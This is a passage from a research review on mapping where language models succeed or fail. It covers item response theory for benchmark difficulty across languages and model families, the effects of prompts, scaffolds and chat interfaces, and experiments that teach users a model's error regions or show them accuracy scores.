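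However, unrelated rankings give $1/m$ on average rather than zero. That is 0.09 for 11 languages and 0.14 for 7. The ranges for Global MMLU cover its six subject areas.

| Item property | W on MGSM | W on Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.54 | 0.51–0.66 |
| Guessing | 0.41 | 0.37–0.55 |
| Discrimination | 0.19 | 0.13–0.32 |

Question difficulty rankings are moderately similar across languages. A W of 0.54 for 11 languages means that the rankings for pairs of languages have an average correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian, but only 0.19 between French and Telugu.

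Discrimination estimates hardly agree across languages, with an average correlation of 0.10 between pairs of languages. Noise in the estimates explains only part of this. When Dhar and colleagues split the models in half at random and estimated discrimination in each half for the same language, the two sets of estimates correlated at about 0.61. The 90% boundary depends on discrimination, so a map that uses English discrimination estimates could put the boundary in the wrong place in another language even if the difficulties are right.

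### Anchor items and logits

Agreement about how questions rank by difficulty doesn't show how much a question's difficulty changed. Difficulties from separate fits can't be compared directly, because each fit has its own zero point. If models get fewer Swahili questions right, the questions may be harder or the models may have less ability in Swahili.

Exam boards handle this with anchor items, questions that they assume are equally difficult in both versions. As anchors, Dhar and colleagues chose the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, which on MGSM was 63 of 250. Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.5 in the English fit and 0.3 in the Swahili fit, so the scales are 0.8 apart. If another question has a difficulty of 0.2 in English and 2.0 in Swahili, 0.8 of the 1.8 increase is the difference between the scales, and the remaining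 1.0 is a change in that question's difficulty.

These shifts are in logits. The logit of a probability $P$ is the natural logarithm of its odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. In the Rasch model, the logit of the probability of success equals ability minus difficulty, so when a question becomes one logit harder, the odds of success fall by a factor of about 2.7.

On MGSM, 48% of the tested questions shifted significantly in difficulty relative to English, and the average shift across all tested questions, in either direction, was 1.14 logits. On Global MMLU, 32% shifted significantly and the average was 1.50 logits. If a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, a 1.14-logit increase in difficulty lowers that chance to 74%, and a 1.50-logit increase lowers it to 67%. For a model with an even chance of success, Dhar and colleagues put the average change at about 22 percentage points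 across all tested questions and about 38 points on those that shifted significantly.

The percentages leave out the anchors. If none of those moved, the share of all questions that shifted is about 36% on MGSM and 24% on Global MMLU. Random error also inflates the average shift, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out when only the size of each shift counts. But it is unlikely to account for more than a small part of the shifts in Swahili:

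| Global MMLU in | Questions that shifted significantly | Average shift in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21% | 1.05 |
| French | 22% | 1.12 |
| German | 25% | 1.33 |
| Chinese | 26% | 1.42 |
| Japanese | 27% | 1.41 |
| Swahili | 69% | 2.67 |

If a question becomes 2.67 logits harder, a model's chance of answering it correctly falls from 90% to 38%. An English map is therefore of little use for individual questions in Swahili, even when corrected for the models' lower ability in that language.

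Subject also matters, though it is less clear how. Dhar and colleagues recommend science and technology questions as more stable, because their difficulty rankings agreed better across languages than those in other subjects. But these questions also had the highest share of significant shifts in difficulty, at 45%, compared with 24% in the humanities. Both can be true if science questions vary more in difficulty, since a question's difficulty can then change a lot without changing its rank much. The shifts matter more than the ranks for a reliability map, because the map has to show how often a model succeeds.

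The study can't separate poor translation from a model's weakness in a language. If a translator garbled a question, a user who writes good Swahili won't run into the same problem. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing the questions whose difficulty changed between languages. That would improve the benchmark, but it would improve a map of the model's reliability only where translation caused the change.

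### Why the ranking of models hardly changed

Although so many questions moved, Dhar and colleagues could still rank models well with half the questions. They chose the most informative half under the Rasch model and checked the ranking on models they had left out when estimating difficulty. Within a language, the ranking from this half correlated with the ranking from all the questions at 0.97 on MGSM and 1.00 on Global MMLU. When they chose the questions in one language and ranked the models in another, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.88.

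A random half of MGSM gives a correlation of about 0.96, so the results there are weak evidence on whether difficulty carries over. On Global MMLU a random half gives about 0.70, and choosing questions by difficulty clearly helps. The correlation within a language may be perfect because nearly all models answered the discarded questions the same way, in which case dropping them could hardly change the ranking.

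A ranking can stay the same despite large shifts in question difficulty. In an invented example, all the questions have difficulty 0 in English, and translation makes half of them 1.5 logits easier and the other half 1.5 logits harder.

| | English | Easier half | Harder half | Whole translated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 1 | 73% | 92% | 38% | 65% |
| Model with ability 0 | 50% | 82% | 18% | 50% |

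The stronger model still scores 15 points higher, so someone choosing between the two would make the right choice, but someone who expects it to get 73% of the questions right will be badly wrong about both halves. Rankings stay the same because a shift in difficulty affects both models in the same direction.

Shifts in opposite directions don't cancel out at the 90% boundary either. If half the questions at that boundary become 1.5 logits harder and half become 1.5 logits easier, the model gets 67% of the first group right and 98% of the second, for an average of 82%. So even if a mapmaker measures the model's ability in the new language perfectly, the model can make almost twice as many errors as expected at the published 90% boundary.

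*The Masked Advantage* (2026), which studies how well models can use cultural knowledge in local languages, assumes that a question is equally difficult in every language and attributes differences in performance to ability. That assumption may be reasonable for comparing averages over many questions, where shifts in difficulty partly cancel out, but it isn't safe for predicting success on a particular question.

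All the models in the cross-language study had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and both benchmarks were originally in English. Larger models may be more consistent across languages, but nobody seems to have repeated the analysis with them.

### Locating a question's boundary with six models

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BSDProbe, a method that locates each question's boundary without assuming an S-shaped curve or calibrating on hundreds of models. It orders six models by their accuracy on a benchmark. Each model answers each question 20 times, giving six success rates per question. If a model does worse on a question than the one before it, the method replaces both rates with their average, and repeats this until the rates never fall from one model to the next.

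The method places the weakest model at 0 and the strongest at 1, with equal steps between neighbours. A question's boundary position is where the success rate has completed half of its rise. Its boundary width is the distance between the points where the rate has completed a quarter and three quarters of its rise, and a narrow boundary is like a high discrimination in item response theory. Suppose six models, from weakest to strongest, have success rates of 0%, 10%, 20%, 90%, 100% and 100%. The rate reaches 50% between the third and fourth models, at position 0.49. It reaches 25% at 0.41 and 75% at 0.56, so the width is about 0.14. If the rate instead rose evenly from 0% to 100%, the position and width would both be 0.5.

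These numbers are hard to use on a map for two reasons. First, the boundary position doesn't always mark a 50% success rate. If success on a question rises from 60% to 100%, the boundary is where the success rate is 80%. Second, equal steps don't represent equal gains in ability. On MMLU, accuracy rises by 20 percentage points between the two smallest Qwen3 models but by only three between the two largest.

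### When stronger models do worse

The method also flags a question when stronger models do worse on it than weaker ones by more than chance would readily explain. Hu and colleagues ran this check on three series of six models: the Qwen3 family, the older Qwen2.5 family, and a mixed series of Llama, GLM and DeepSeek models. The table gives the share of questions they flagged.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed series |
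|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA, facts about people and things | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K, school maths | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH, competition maths | 8% | 4% | 7% |

If half the questions on a benchmark were harder for stronger models, no single ability scale could predict success on them. But some questions were flagged because of errors in the questions or answer keys. One GSM8K problem asks how many reports Vince staples between 8:00 AM and 11:00 PM at a rate of 30 every 15 minutes. The answer is 1,800, but the answer key gives 360, apparently because its author calculated the time until 11:00 AM. The three largest Qwen3 models answered 1,800 every time but were marked wrong, while the second smallest model gave 360 in 19 of 20 attempts and got credit for it.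 In a flagged GPQA question, two of the four options were the same correct answer, but only one was counted as correct.

Hu and colleagues give one such example for each benchmark, but don't estimate how many of the flagged questions are faulty. A flag alone doesn't show whether a question has a bad answer key or reveals a real weakness.

The high rate on GPQA probably also reflects models that didn't know the answers. The two smallest Qwen3 models scored 29.0% and 29.7%, when guessing gives 25%. If two models both guess, but each gives the same guess every time a question is repeated, the lower-ranked model will be right and the higher-ranked one wrong on about 19% of questions. Twenty repetitions make this look like strong evidence of a reversal, but they show only that each model answers consistently.

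The GPQA flags also depend heavily on the choice of models. When Hu and colleagues kept only the weakest Qwen3 model, the strongest and one in the middle, 24% to 34% of the GPQA questions gained or lost a flag, compared with only 5% or 6% on GSM8K. The largest models in the study had 32 billion parameters, and the Qwen3 models answered without extended reasoning, so current models may produce fewer reversals.

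The gap between 4% and 28% on GSM8K suggests that order is more regular within a family than across families. But four of the six models in the mixed series scored between 92% and 95% on it, and models with scores that close can easily swap places on individual questions.

Kordi and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 models showed that success is easier to predict on groups of questions than on single questions. A map that gives a success rate for each group is therefore more reliable than one that predicts success on a single question.

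### Questions that suit one model family

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) provides stronger evidence on model families. Zheng and Yang tested for DIF between the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, using answers from 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark.

They split the models into two equal groups so that no developer or other owner had models in both. Using one group, they selected the half of each benchmark's questions on which model families differed least, while keeping the same mix of subjects and difficulty. They then used these questions to score the models in the other group.

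The overall ranking barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families swapped places. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% swapped on four of the five benchmarks. Random selections of the same number of questions typically swapped 11% to 25% of these pairs. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, the two methods swapped about the same share. Someone who picks a Llama model over a Qwen model because of a half-point lead may be relying on a difference that depends on which questions were in the test.

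For a map, it matters more that the differences on individual questions were partly repeatable. The family effects Zheng and Yang estimated in the two halves correlated at 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark. The same question can therefore be harder for one family than for another of similar ability, and a difficulty estimated from all the families together will be somewhat wrong for each.

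The study doesn't support advice such as "don't use Llama for geography", because users can't tell from a model's developer which questions will be hard for it. No family gained on every benchmark when the researchers removed the questions with large differences between families. The researchers also had two language models compare the content of 250 questions that showed large differences with 250 similar ones that didn't, and found no reliable distinction.

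### Prompts, tools and chat windows

A map can also fail when only the wording of the prompt changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews a study of 20 models on 39 tasks, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the scores and the ranking of models. In another experiment it reviews, the largest Llama-2 chat model scored 45 percentage points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and current models are probably less sensitive to wording. Still, a mapmaker should test several wordings of each question and publish the spread of scores as well as the average.

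Agents bring another source of variation, because the same model can run inside different scaffolds. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its instructions and its tools, such as a command line. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, added a separate ability for the scaffold to the Rasch model:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m+\theta_s-b)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $\theta_s$ is the scaffold's, and $b$ is the task's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 in a scaffold with an ability of 0.5 has a 62% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 1. In a scaffold with an ability of −0.5, its chance is 38%.

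This formula worked well for new pairings of a familiar model and a familiar scaffold. On two programming benchmarks, its AUROC was 0.93 and 0.92, compared with 0.85 and 0.84 for predictions based only on how often other agents had solved each task. So someone mapping reliability may not need to test every pair. The predictions still need some checking, since the error in an agent's predicted ability averaged 0.79 on one of the benchmarks. With an error of that size, an agent predicted to have a 50% chance of solving a task could actually have a 31% or 69% chance.

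Ge and colleagues also predicted success on new benchmarks by estimating each task's difficulty from its description, code and solution. The AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.74, slightly below ADeLe's average of 0.75 on new benchmarks of a different kind. They warn that the simple sum may stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

Ordinary users talk to a model in a chat window, but researchers usually test it through an API, which lets a program send it questions directly. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. At that difference, a model that gets 90% of questions right through the API would make about a third more errors in the chat window.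 Changing the API's settings to imitate the chat window did not reliably remove the gap. The companies don't reveal exactly which model answers in the chat window, so some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

A map should also show whether web search was on, because search can change the results and sometimes makes them worse. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 401 questions about social bias and safety, and found that turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight points. These questions mostly call for judgement, so the result may not hold for questions about recent facts, where search should help.

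People seem to make a larger difference than the chat window does. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) gave participants 396 MMLU questions on maths, physics and moral judgement to answer by talking to GPT-4o or a small Llama model, and also put the questions directly to the models. When the models had to reply with a single letter, as in many benchmarks, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by 21 points on average. The difference fell to 10 points when the models could reply freely.

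A model's accuracy on individual questions correlated only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. The correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if working with a person made no difference. People sometimes left out part of the question, which made it harder for the model to answer, and sometimes noticed the model's mistakes. As a result, GPT-4o's lead over the small Llama model shrank from 25 points when the models worked alone to 9 when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when people first tried the question themselves.

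A formula that combined people's unaided accuracy with the model's own predicted the accuracy they reached together only imperfectly, with a correlation of 0.55 to 0.63. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might ask for the information missing from people's questions. But anyone mapping how often people end up with the right answer would still have to test the model on the incomplete questions people type and score the answers they finally choose.

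## Teaching people where a model fails

People who work out a model's weak spots for themselves often get them wrong, so some researchers have tried teaching them. Users have to learn what *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the error boundary, which separates the cases a model gets right from those it gets wrong. In the study, people played a game in which an AI named Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. Accepting Marvin's verdict earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Players could instead press a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. When Marvin failed on all small circles and nothing else, players gradually learned to overrule it on small circles. They did worse when the rule describing its failures was more complicated or the objects had more features. They could still learn the rule when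 Marvin failed on only 85% of the objects that fitted it, as long as it never failed on the others. But when it also failed on 15% of the others, only about half the players made the right choice, even late in the game. The best strategy was the same as before, although accepting Marvin's verdict on those other objects now earned 1 cent on average instead of 4. Language models usually make errors on both sides of any boundary, so their users may need to be told where it lies.

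### Turning errors into lessons

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built software that finds where a model is reliable and where it fails, then writes lessons to teach people the difference. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers asked participants to describe for themselves the regions where an AI did well or badly. Only half did so accurately, and they performed significantly better than the rest.

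The software uses data on how people answer on their own, how the AI answers, and when people choose to use the AI. It represents each image or question as a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, and searches for regions where people would gain most by changing whether they use the AI. Suppose that on 100 photos of empty highways at night, people get 70 right on their own and the AI gets 90 right. The rule "use the AI here" gains 20 right answers if people currently ignore the AI on such photos, and none if they already use it. A region must be neither too small nor too large, and the same advice must be right for most of the cases in it.

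A language model then reads captions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside, and describes the region in a sentence that distinguishes the two groups. The software looks for counterexamples, such as a case outside the region that fits the sentence, adds them to the examples and has the model revise the sentence. In one example, the first description mentioned a highway at night but not that the road was empty, because captions mention cars only when cars are present. After two corrections, the description included the lack of traffic.

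Participants first read a card with general facts about the AI. On the driving task, they read that the AI was right on 90% of images with more than five traffic lights, but only 62% of those with one to four. They then took one lesson for each region. In each lesson, they tried one example and learned whether their answer and the AI's were right. They then read a description of the region, advice to use or ignore the AI there, and how well people and the AI did in it. At the end, they repeated any lessons whose examples they had got wrong.

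### Better results on driving images but not on exam questions

In the driving task, participants said whether a blurred street photo contained a traffic light. Each group had 50 people, who judged 20 photos each. In the exam task, participants answered 15 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and could see GPT-3.5's answer with a one-sentence explanation. The questions came from five subjects where GPT-3.5 did much better than its average, five where it did much worse, and four in between, so there was a pattern to learn.

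| | Driving images | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with advice also shown during the test | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| No lessons, with advice shown during the test | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the driving images, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Participants also used the AI's answer more often (on 25.5% of the images, up from 16.5%), so some of the gain may have come from reducing under-reliance.

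It is less clear that the regions or their descriptions mattered. Another group practised on examples from regions found by an older method, with no descriptions or advice, and reached 80.4%. That was not significantly better than having no lessons, which Mozannar and colleagues take as a sign that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the whole gain. But it was not significantly worse than 82.6% either, since the gap is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

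On MMLU, accuracy was 0.6 points lower with the lessons than without them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +4 points, so the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Showing the advice without any lessons lowered accuracy by five points, though this may be due to chance (p = 0.10 after correction).

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons for the lack of improvement. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and its explanations sometimes expressed uncertainty, which already warned people about doubtful answers. The card may be a third reason. Every participant saw it, so even those without lessons probably knew some of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses. The experiment therefore measured what lessons add to a rough competence map.

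### Coverage and error ratio

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigates why the MMLU lessons failed. The model's errors might have followed no pattern worth teaching, the software might have missed a pattern that did exist, or the accuracy of people's final answers might have been the wrong thing to measure.

To decide whether a group of questions is worth a lesson, the researchers, from the University of Utah, use two numbers:

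$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{all the model's wrong answers}}$$

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{wrong answers in the group}}{\text{right answers in the group}}$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Three overlapping groups might look like this:

| Invented group | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mathematics | 300 | 140 | 70% | 0.47 |
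| Fractions | 70 | 50 | 25% | 0.71 |
| Dividing mixed numbers | 1 | 9 | 4.5% | 9 |

A user who avoids the model for all mathematics escapes most of its errors but gives up 300 right answers. If she avoids it only for dividing mixed numbers, she gives up almost no right answers but escapes few errors. Avoiding it for fractions is a compromise between the two. At an error ratio of 0.71, she gives up 1.4 right answers for every wrong one she avoids.

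Stringham and colleagues counted a group of questions as teachable if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least one question in three wrong. On MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted by 49 curriculum standards, GPT-3.5 had five teachable groups, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. On MMLU's health questions, two teachable subjects accounted for 36.7% of its errors. On MMLU's mathematics questions, every subject met the threshold, so the lesson would be not to use GPT-3.5 for maths.

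Stronger models tend to have fewer teachable groups. On MathCAMPS, GPT-4o had only one, which held 11.2% of its errors, so someone who always followed that lesson would still run into about eight of every nine errors. Current models are much stronger, and there may be no group of school maths questions that they get wrong a third of the time. Stringham and colleagues accept that rare failures and high-stakes uses may call for a lower threshold, but lowering it means giving up more right answers for each error avoided.

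### Whether software can find the groups

Stringham and colleagues then tested whether software could find these groups without being given them. In the simplest method, direct prompting, they gave GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong and asked what the questions had in common. They also tested a 2023 method by Mozannar and colleagues. A language model compared each known group with the closest description a method had produced and scored the match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). The method's recall is the average of these scores. A description that scores 4 is generally detailed enough for teaching, but one that scores 3 often leaves out something important.

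| Questions and model | Known groups | Direct prompting | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathCAMPS, GPT-4o | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3.67 | 3.13 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Sonnet | 7 | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 3.92 | 3.00 |
| MathCAMPS, Claude 3 Haiku | 7 | 3.66 | 3.05 |
| MMLU mathematics, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 4.47 | 2.40 |
| MMLU health, GPT-3.5 | 2 | 3.50 | 2.67 |

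Direct prompting did better in five of the seven cases, but it reached 4 in only one. Its description of errors in abstract algebra mentioned field extensions, eigenvectors and cyclic groups. The 2023 method's description referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which a user could apply to almost any maths question.

These scores don't prove that the lessons in the 2023 experiment were equally vague. For that experiment, Mozannar and colleagues also gave their software the subject of each question, which should have made the groups easier to find. Recall also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a method could describe every known group correctly, add several that the model handles well, and still get a perfect score while teaching users to refuse good answers.

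### Twenty people before and after the lessons

Stringham and colleagues also repeated the MMLU experiment with a different measure. For each of 20 questions, participants said whether they would use the AI, or that they were uncertain, instead of answering the question. They then took the lessons from the 2023 experiment and went through the same 20 questions again.

Of the 20 participants, 18 improved. The average improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.0009), with an effect size of 0.88, which is usually considered large. That effect size appears to be the average gain divided by the spread of individual gains, so it reflects how consistently people improved more than how much. On a scale from 0 to 1, people without graduate training in computer science gained 0.20 on average, and those with it gained 0.11. After the lessons, at least one participant was still right only 25% of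 the time.

Scores rose in ten subjects and fell in four. These are some of the largest changes, along with the result for questions that fitted none of the lessons:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High-school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |
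| Questions that fitted no lesson | 0.00 | 0.63 |

Nearly all the subjects in which people improved were covered in the lessons, and none of the subjects in which they got worse were. Participants learned that the model did well on sociology and seem to have applied this to moral scenarios, where it was likely to fail. They predicted failure there 16 times before the lessons and three times afterwards. They also became too suspicious of the model in statistics and machine learning, probably because another lesson taught them that it was weak at calculation.

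The evidence that the lessons worked is weaker than the p-value suggests. The study had no control group, so some people might have improved just by thinking about the same questions again. The researchers used their own network to recruit doctoral students in language processing and their friends, after a pilot with paid strangers went badly. These participants may have tried harder than ordinary users to learn the lessons and give the answers the researchers hoped for.

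The scoring may also account for much of the gain. Stringham and colleagues marked answers against the lessons, but five of each participant's 20 questions fitted none of the lessons, and the right response to these was apparently "uncertain". Participants could not have known this before the lessons, and they scored zero on these questions. If the five questions counted towards the total, going from zero to 63% on them would by itself raise the average score by about 0.16. That would equal most of the reported gain, and it would not show whether people had learned where the model fails.

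Even a real gain in prediction might not have changed anyone's behaviour. Nobody in this study had to answer a question or decide whether to accept the model's answer, so it didn't measure over-reliance or under-reliance directly.

### Knowing that a model is weak but having nothing better

A person can predict a model's failures perfectly and still have no better option than to use it. Suppose half of a user's questions are about marketing, where the model is right 90% of the time, and half are about logic, where it is right 45% of the time. If she gets 35% of logic questions right on her own, she should accept the model's answers on those too, even though she expects most of them to be wrong. She will then be right on 67.5% of all the questions, compared with 62.5% if she answers the logic questions herself.

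Accepting every answer counts as 100% over-reliance by the usual measure, even though she could not have done better with the options she had. If she could get 80% of the logic questions right on her own, the same lesson would raise her overall accuracy to 85%.

This may explain why the lessons helped with driving images but not with MMLU. People and the AI were about equally good at spotting traffic lights, so each could make up for the other's mistakes. On MMLU, the model was right far more often than people working alone, and many of its weak subjects were probably hard for them too. Outside an experiment, people can also look up the answer, ask someone who knows or put off the decision, so a warning can help even someone who couldn't answer the question herself. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help users who know that they shouldn't rely on the model but can't do the task alone.

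### Group accuracy and feedback

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with comparison groups that gives some idea of how people use information about groups of cases when making real decisions. The 272 participants judged whether various Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, using facts such as age, education and job. Most also saw the prediction of an AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second program on the AI's mistakes and used it to sort cases into groups. Some participants saw the AI's accuracy "for similar individuals" beside each prediction.

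Those participants were right 81.5% of the time, compared with 79.0% for people who saw only the prediction and 78.0% for people without AI. The 2.5-point advantage over the prediction alone is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. People who were shown the AI's own confidence in each prediction did about as well, at 82.5%.

Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the AI's mistakes came with a high group figure and half with a low one. People who saw a group figure followed the AI's mistakes more often when the figure was high, and less often when it was low, than people who saw only the prediction. A map that wrongly marks a group as safe can therefore lead people to follow more of the AI's mistakes than they would with no map.

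Feedback may matter as much as the lesson. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 earlier studies of people working with AI. Only ten told participants the correct answers as they went along, and none compared people who got this feedback with people who didn't. When participants saw the AI's explanations without feedback, the human–AI team did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, the team did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the interval for that estimate includes zero. These results come from different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

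Practice may also teach people to look for the wrong signs of failure. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han (2026) found that people became better at judging a speech translation system with practice, mainly by noticing surface errors. This would help little with a fluent translation that has the wrong meaning.

### How item response theory could supply better groups

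IRT could improve the choice of groups, although this is an inference from how the models work and no experiment has tested it. In the two-parameter model, without guessing, the expected error ratio at difficulty $b$ is

$$\frac{1-P}{P} = e^{-a(\theta-b)}$$

An error ratio of 0.5 is therefore a boundary at a success rate of two thirds. For the first section's example model (ability 1, discrimination 1.5), that boundary is at a difficulty of 0.54. Its 300 questions form these groups:

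| Difficulty | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 18 | 12% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 | 55% | 4.6 |

A lesson about the two harder levels would cover 88% of the errors. If all 300 questions were about tax, a method that sorted only by subject would put them in one group with an error ratio of 1, and users would be taught not to use the model for tax at all. At the easiest level, they would lose 82 right answers to avoid 18 wrong ones.

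IRT can also help distinguish a weak subject from one whose questions are hard. Suppose a model gets half the questions wrong in both chemistry and history. If the chemistry questions are much harder, the model's ability in chemistry is higher, and people may be able to rely on it for easier chemistry questions. The error ratio doesn't show this difference because it is 1 in both subjects.

But IRT still requires enough questions. If a model gets 7 of 20 wrong, the 95% interval for the error ratio runs from about 0.2 to 1.3.

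Getting people to recognise the groups is harder. "Use the model for tax questions below difficulty 0.54" means nothing to a user. She would need a description in words, with examples on both sides of the boundary. Her own sense of difficulty might mislead her, because models and people often struggle with different questions. If people apply a lesson about sociology to moral scenarios, they may also misjudge which tax questions are easy.

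The boundary is also blurred. In the table, the model fails on 18% of the questions on the safe side and 66% of those on the other. That pattern is less clear than the one Bansal and colleagues' players failed to learn. If people were told the rule, they wouldn't have to discover it, but they might abandon it after the first few exceptions. The players also did better with simple rules, so a short list of lessons is probably more useful than a full map of 30 task families.

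Lessons about where a model fails can go out of date when the model is updated, and users then need new ones. Bansal and colleagues point to earlier work in which an update made an AI more accurate but hurt the human-AI team's performance, because the new version failed where users had learned to trust it.

Searches of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, found no trial that taught people a map built with IRT, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest studies used IRT for other purposes. Kelly and colleagues applied it to people's beliefs about an AI in a trivia study. Participants who saw the true scores changed their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets of questions, then slowly. By the end, they still rated a highly accurate AI about 0.6 questions per set of 12 above an equally accurate person. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*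 (2026) describes a study in which Riedl and Weidmann used IRT to estimate people's ability when working alone and when working with AI. The two abilities were distinct, so a person's skill at a task is not enough to predict how well she will do it with a model's help.

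## Showing people scores and success probabilities

Lessons take time, and users have to remember them. Showing people a number would be easier, either once before they start or beside every answer. The experiments below show what people do with such numbers, though none of the numbers came from IRT.

### Capability scores before use

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Participants first saw a page that scored a model from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity and compared it with others in its family. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of participants, a better model for another third, and a worse one for the rest. Everyone then did three tasks with their assigned model: recreating a picture, writing to a recruiter, and making up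 funny phrases from sets of initials.

The page changed what people thought of the model. Before starting, those who had seen an overstated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who had seen an understated one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed over the three tasks but didn't close. The understated group had better models on average, because nobody can understate the worst model in a family or overstate the best. If experience had fully corrected people's impressions, that group should have ended up giving the higher ratings. Changes in people's opinions depended on whether the model had met their expectations, and had no significant link to the quality of their work.

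The page also changed how people wrote prompts, mainly for the funny phrases. The overstated group sent more, shorter messages and tended to give orders. The understated group wrote longer messages and treated the task more as a collaboration. The overstated group submitted phrases that were about twice as close to the model's own wording.

The model affected the quality of the results, but the description made no significant difference. That finding is less firm than the one about impressions. The published figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 0.8 standard deviations for the overstated group's advantage over the understated group, compared with a gap of about 0.9 between the worst and best models. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with human ratings, although human raters agreed with one another no better.

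Three scores from 1 to 4 are a very coarse competence map. People seem to rely on such a map as they work and correct it only partly, at least within one session. This would help if the map were accurate, because a few odd results wouldn't make people abandon it. But if a company updates its model and leaves the old scores on the page, users may keep underestimating the new model even after trying it.

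Morabito and colleagues didn't measure whether people accepted wrong answers, and their tasks had no single right answer. They also point out that the model produces the text or picture whatever the user thinks of it, whereas a person who gets advice decides whether to use it. An exaggerated score could therefore do more harm with tax questions than it did with funny phrases.

### One accuracy figure for the whole system

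A percentage is more precise than a score from 1 to 4, but it may not change behaviour either. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications. Participants decided alone, then again after seeing the AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read both this figure and an analogy, such as that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast.

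The 75% figure had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI. They made the right decision 54% of the time without the figure, 55% with it, and 48% with the analogy. The AI was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%.

He et al. think people overestimated their own skill, which is plausible. In a pilot, people working without the AI were right only 43% of the time. Someone who believes she is right 80% of the time has no reason to defer to a system that is right 75% of the time, however well she understands percentages. A map would help her only if it also showed her own success rate.

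Another possibility is that people learned nothing new from the 75% figure. He and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. When no accuracy was stated, participants agreed with the AI on about 75% of their final decisions. Stating an accuracy of 60% or 70% didn't change this, and stating 90% or 95% raised agreement only to 80%. The stated accuracy no longer had an effect once participants had seen how the AI actually performed.

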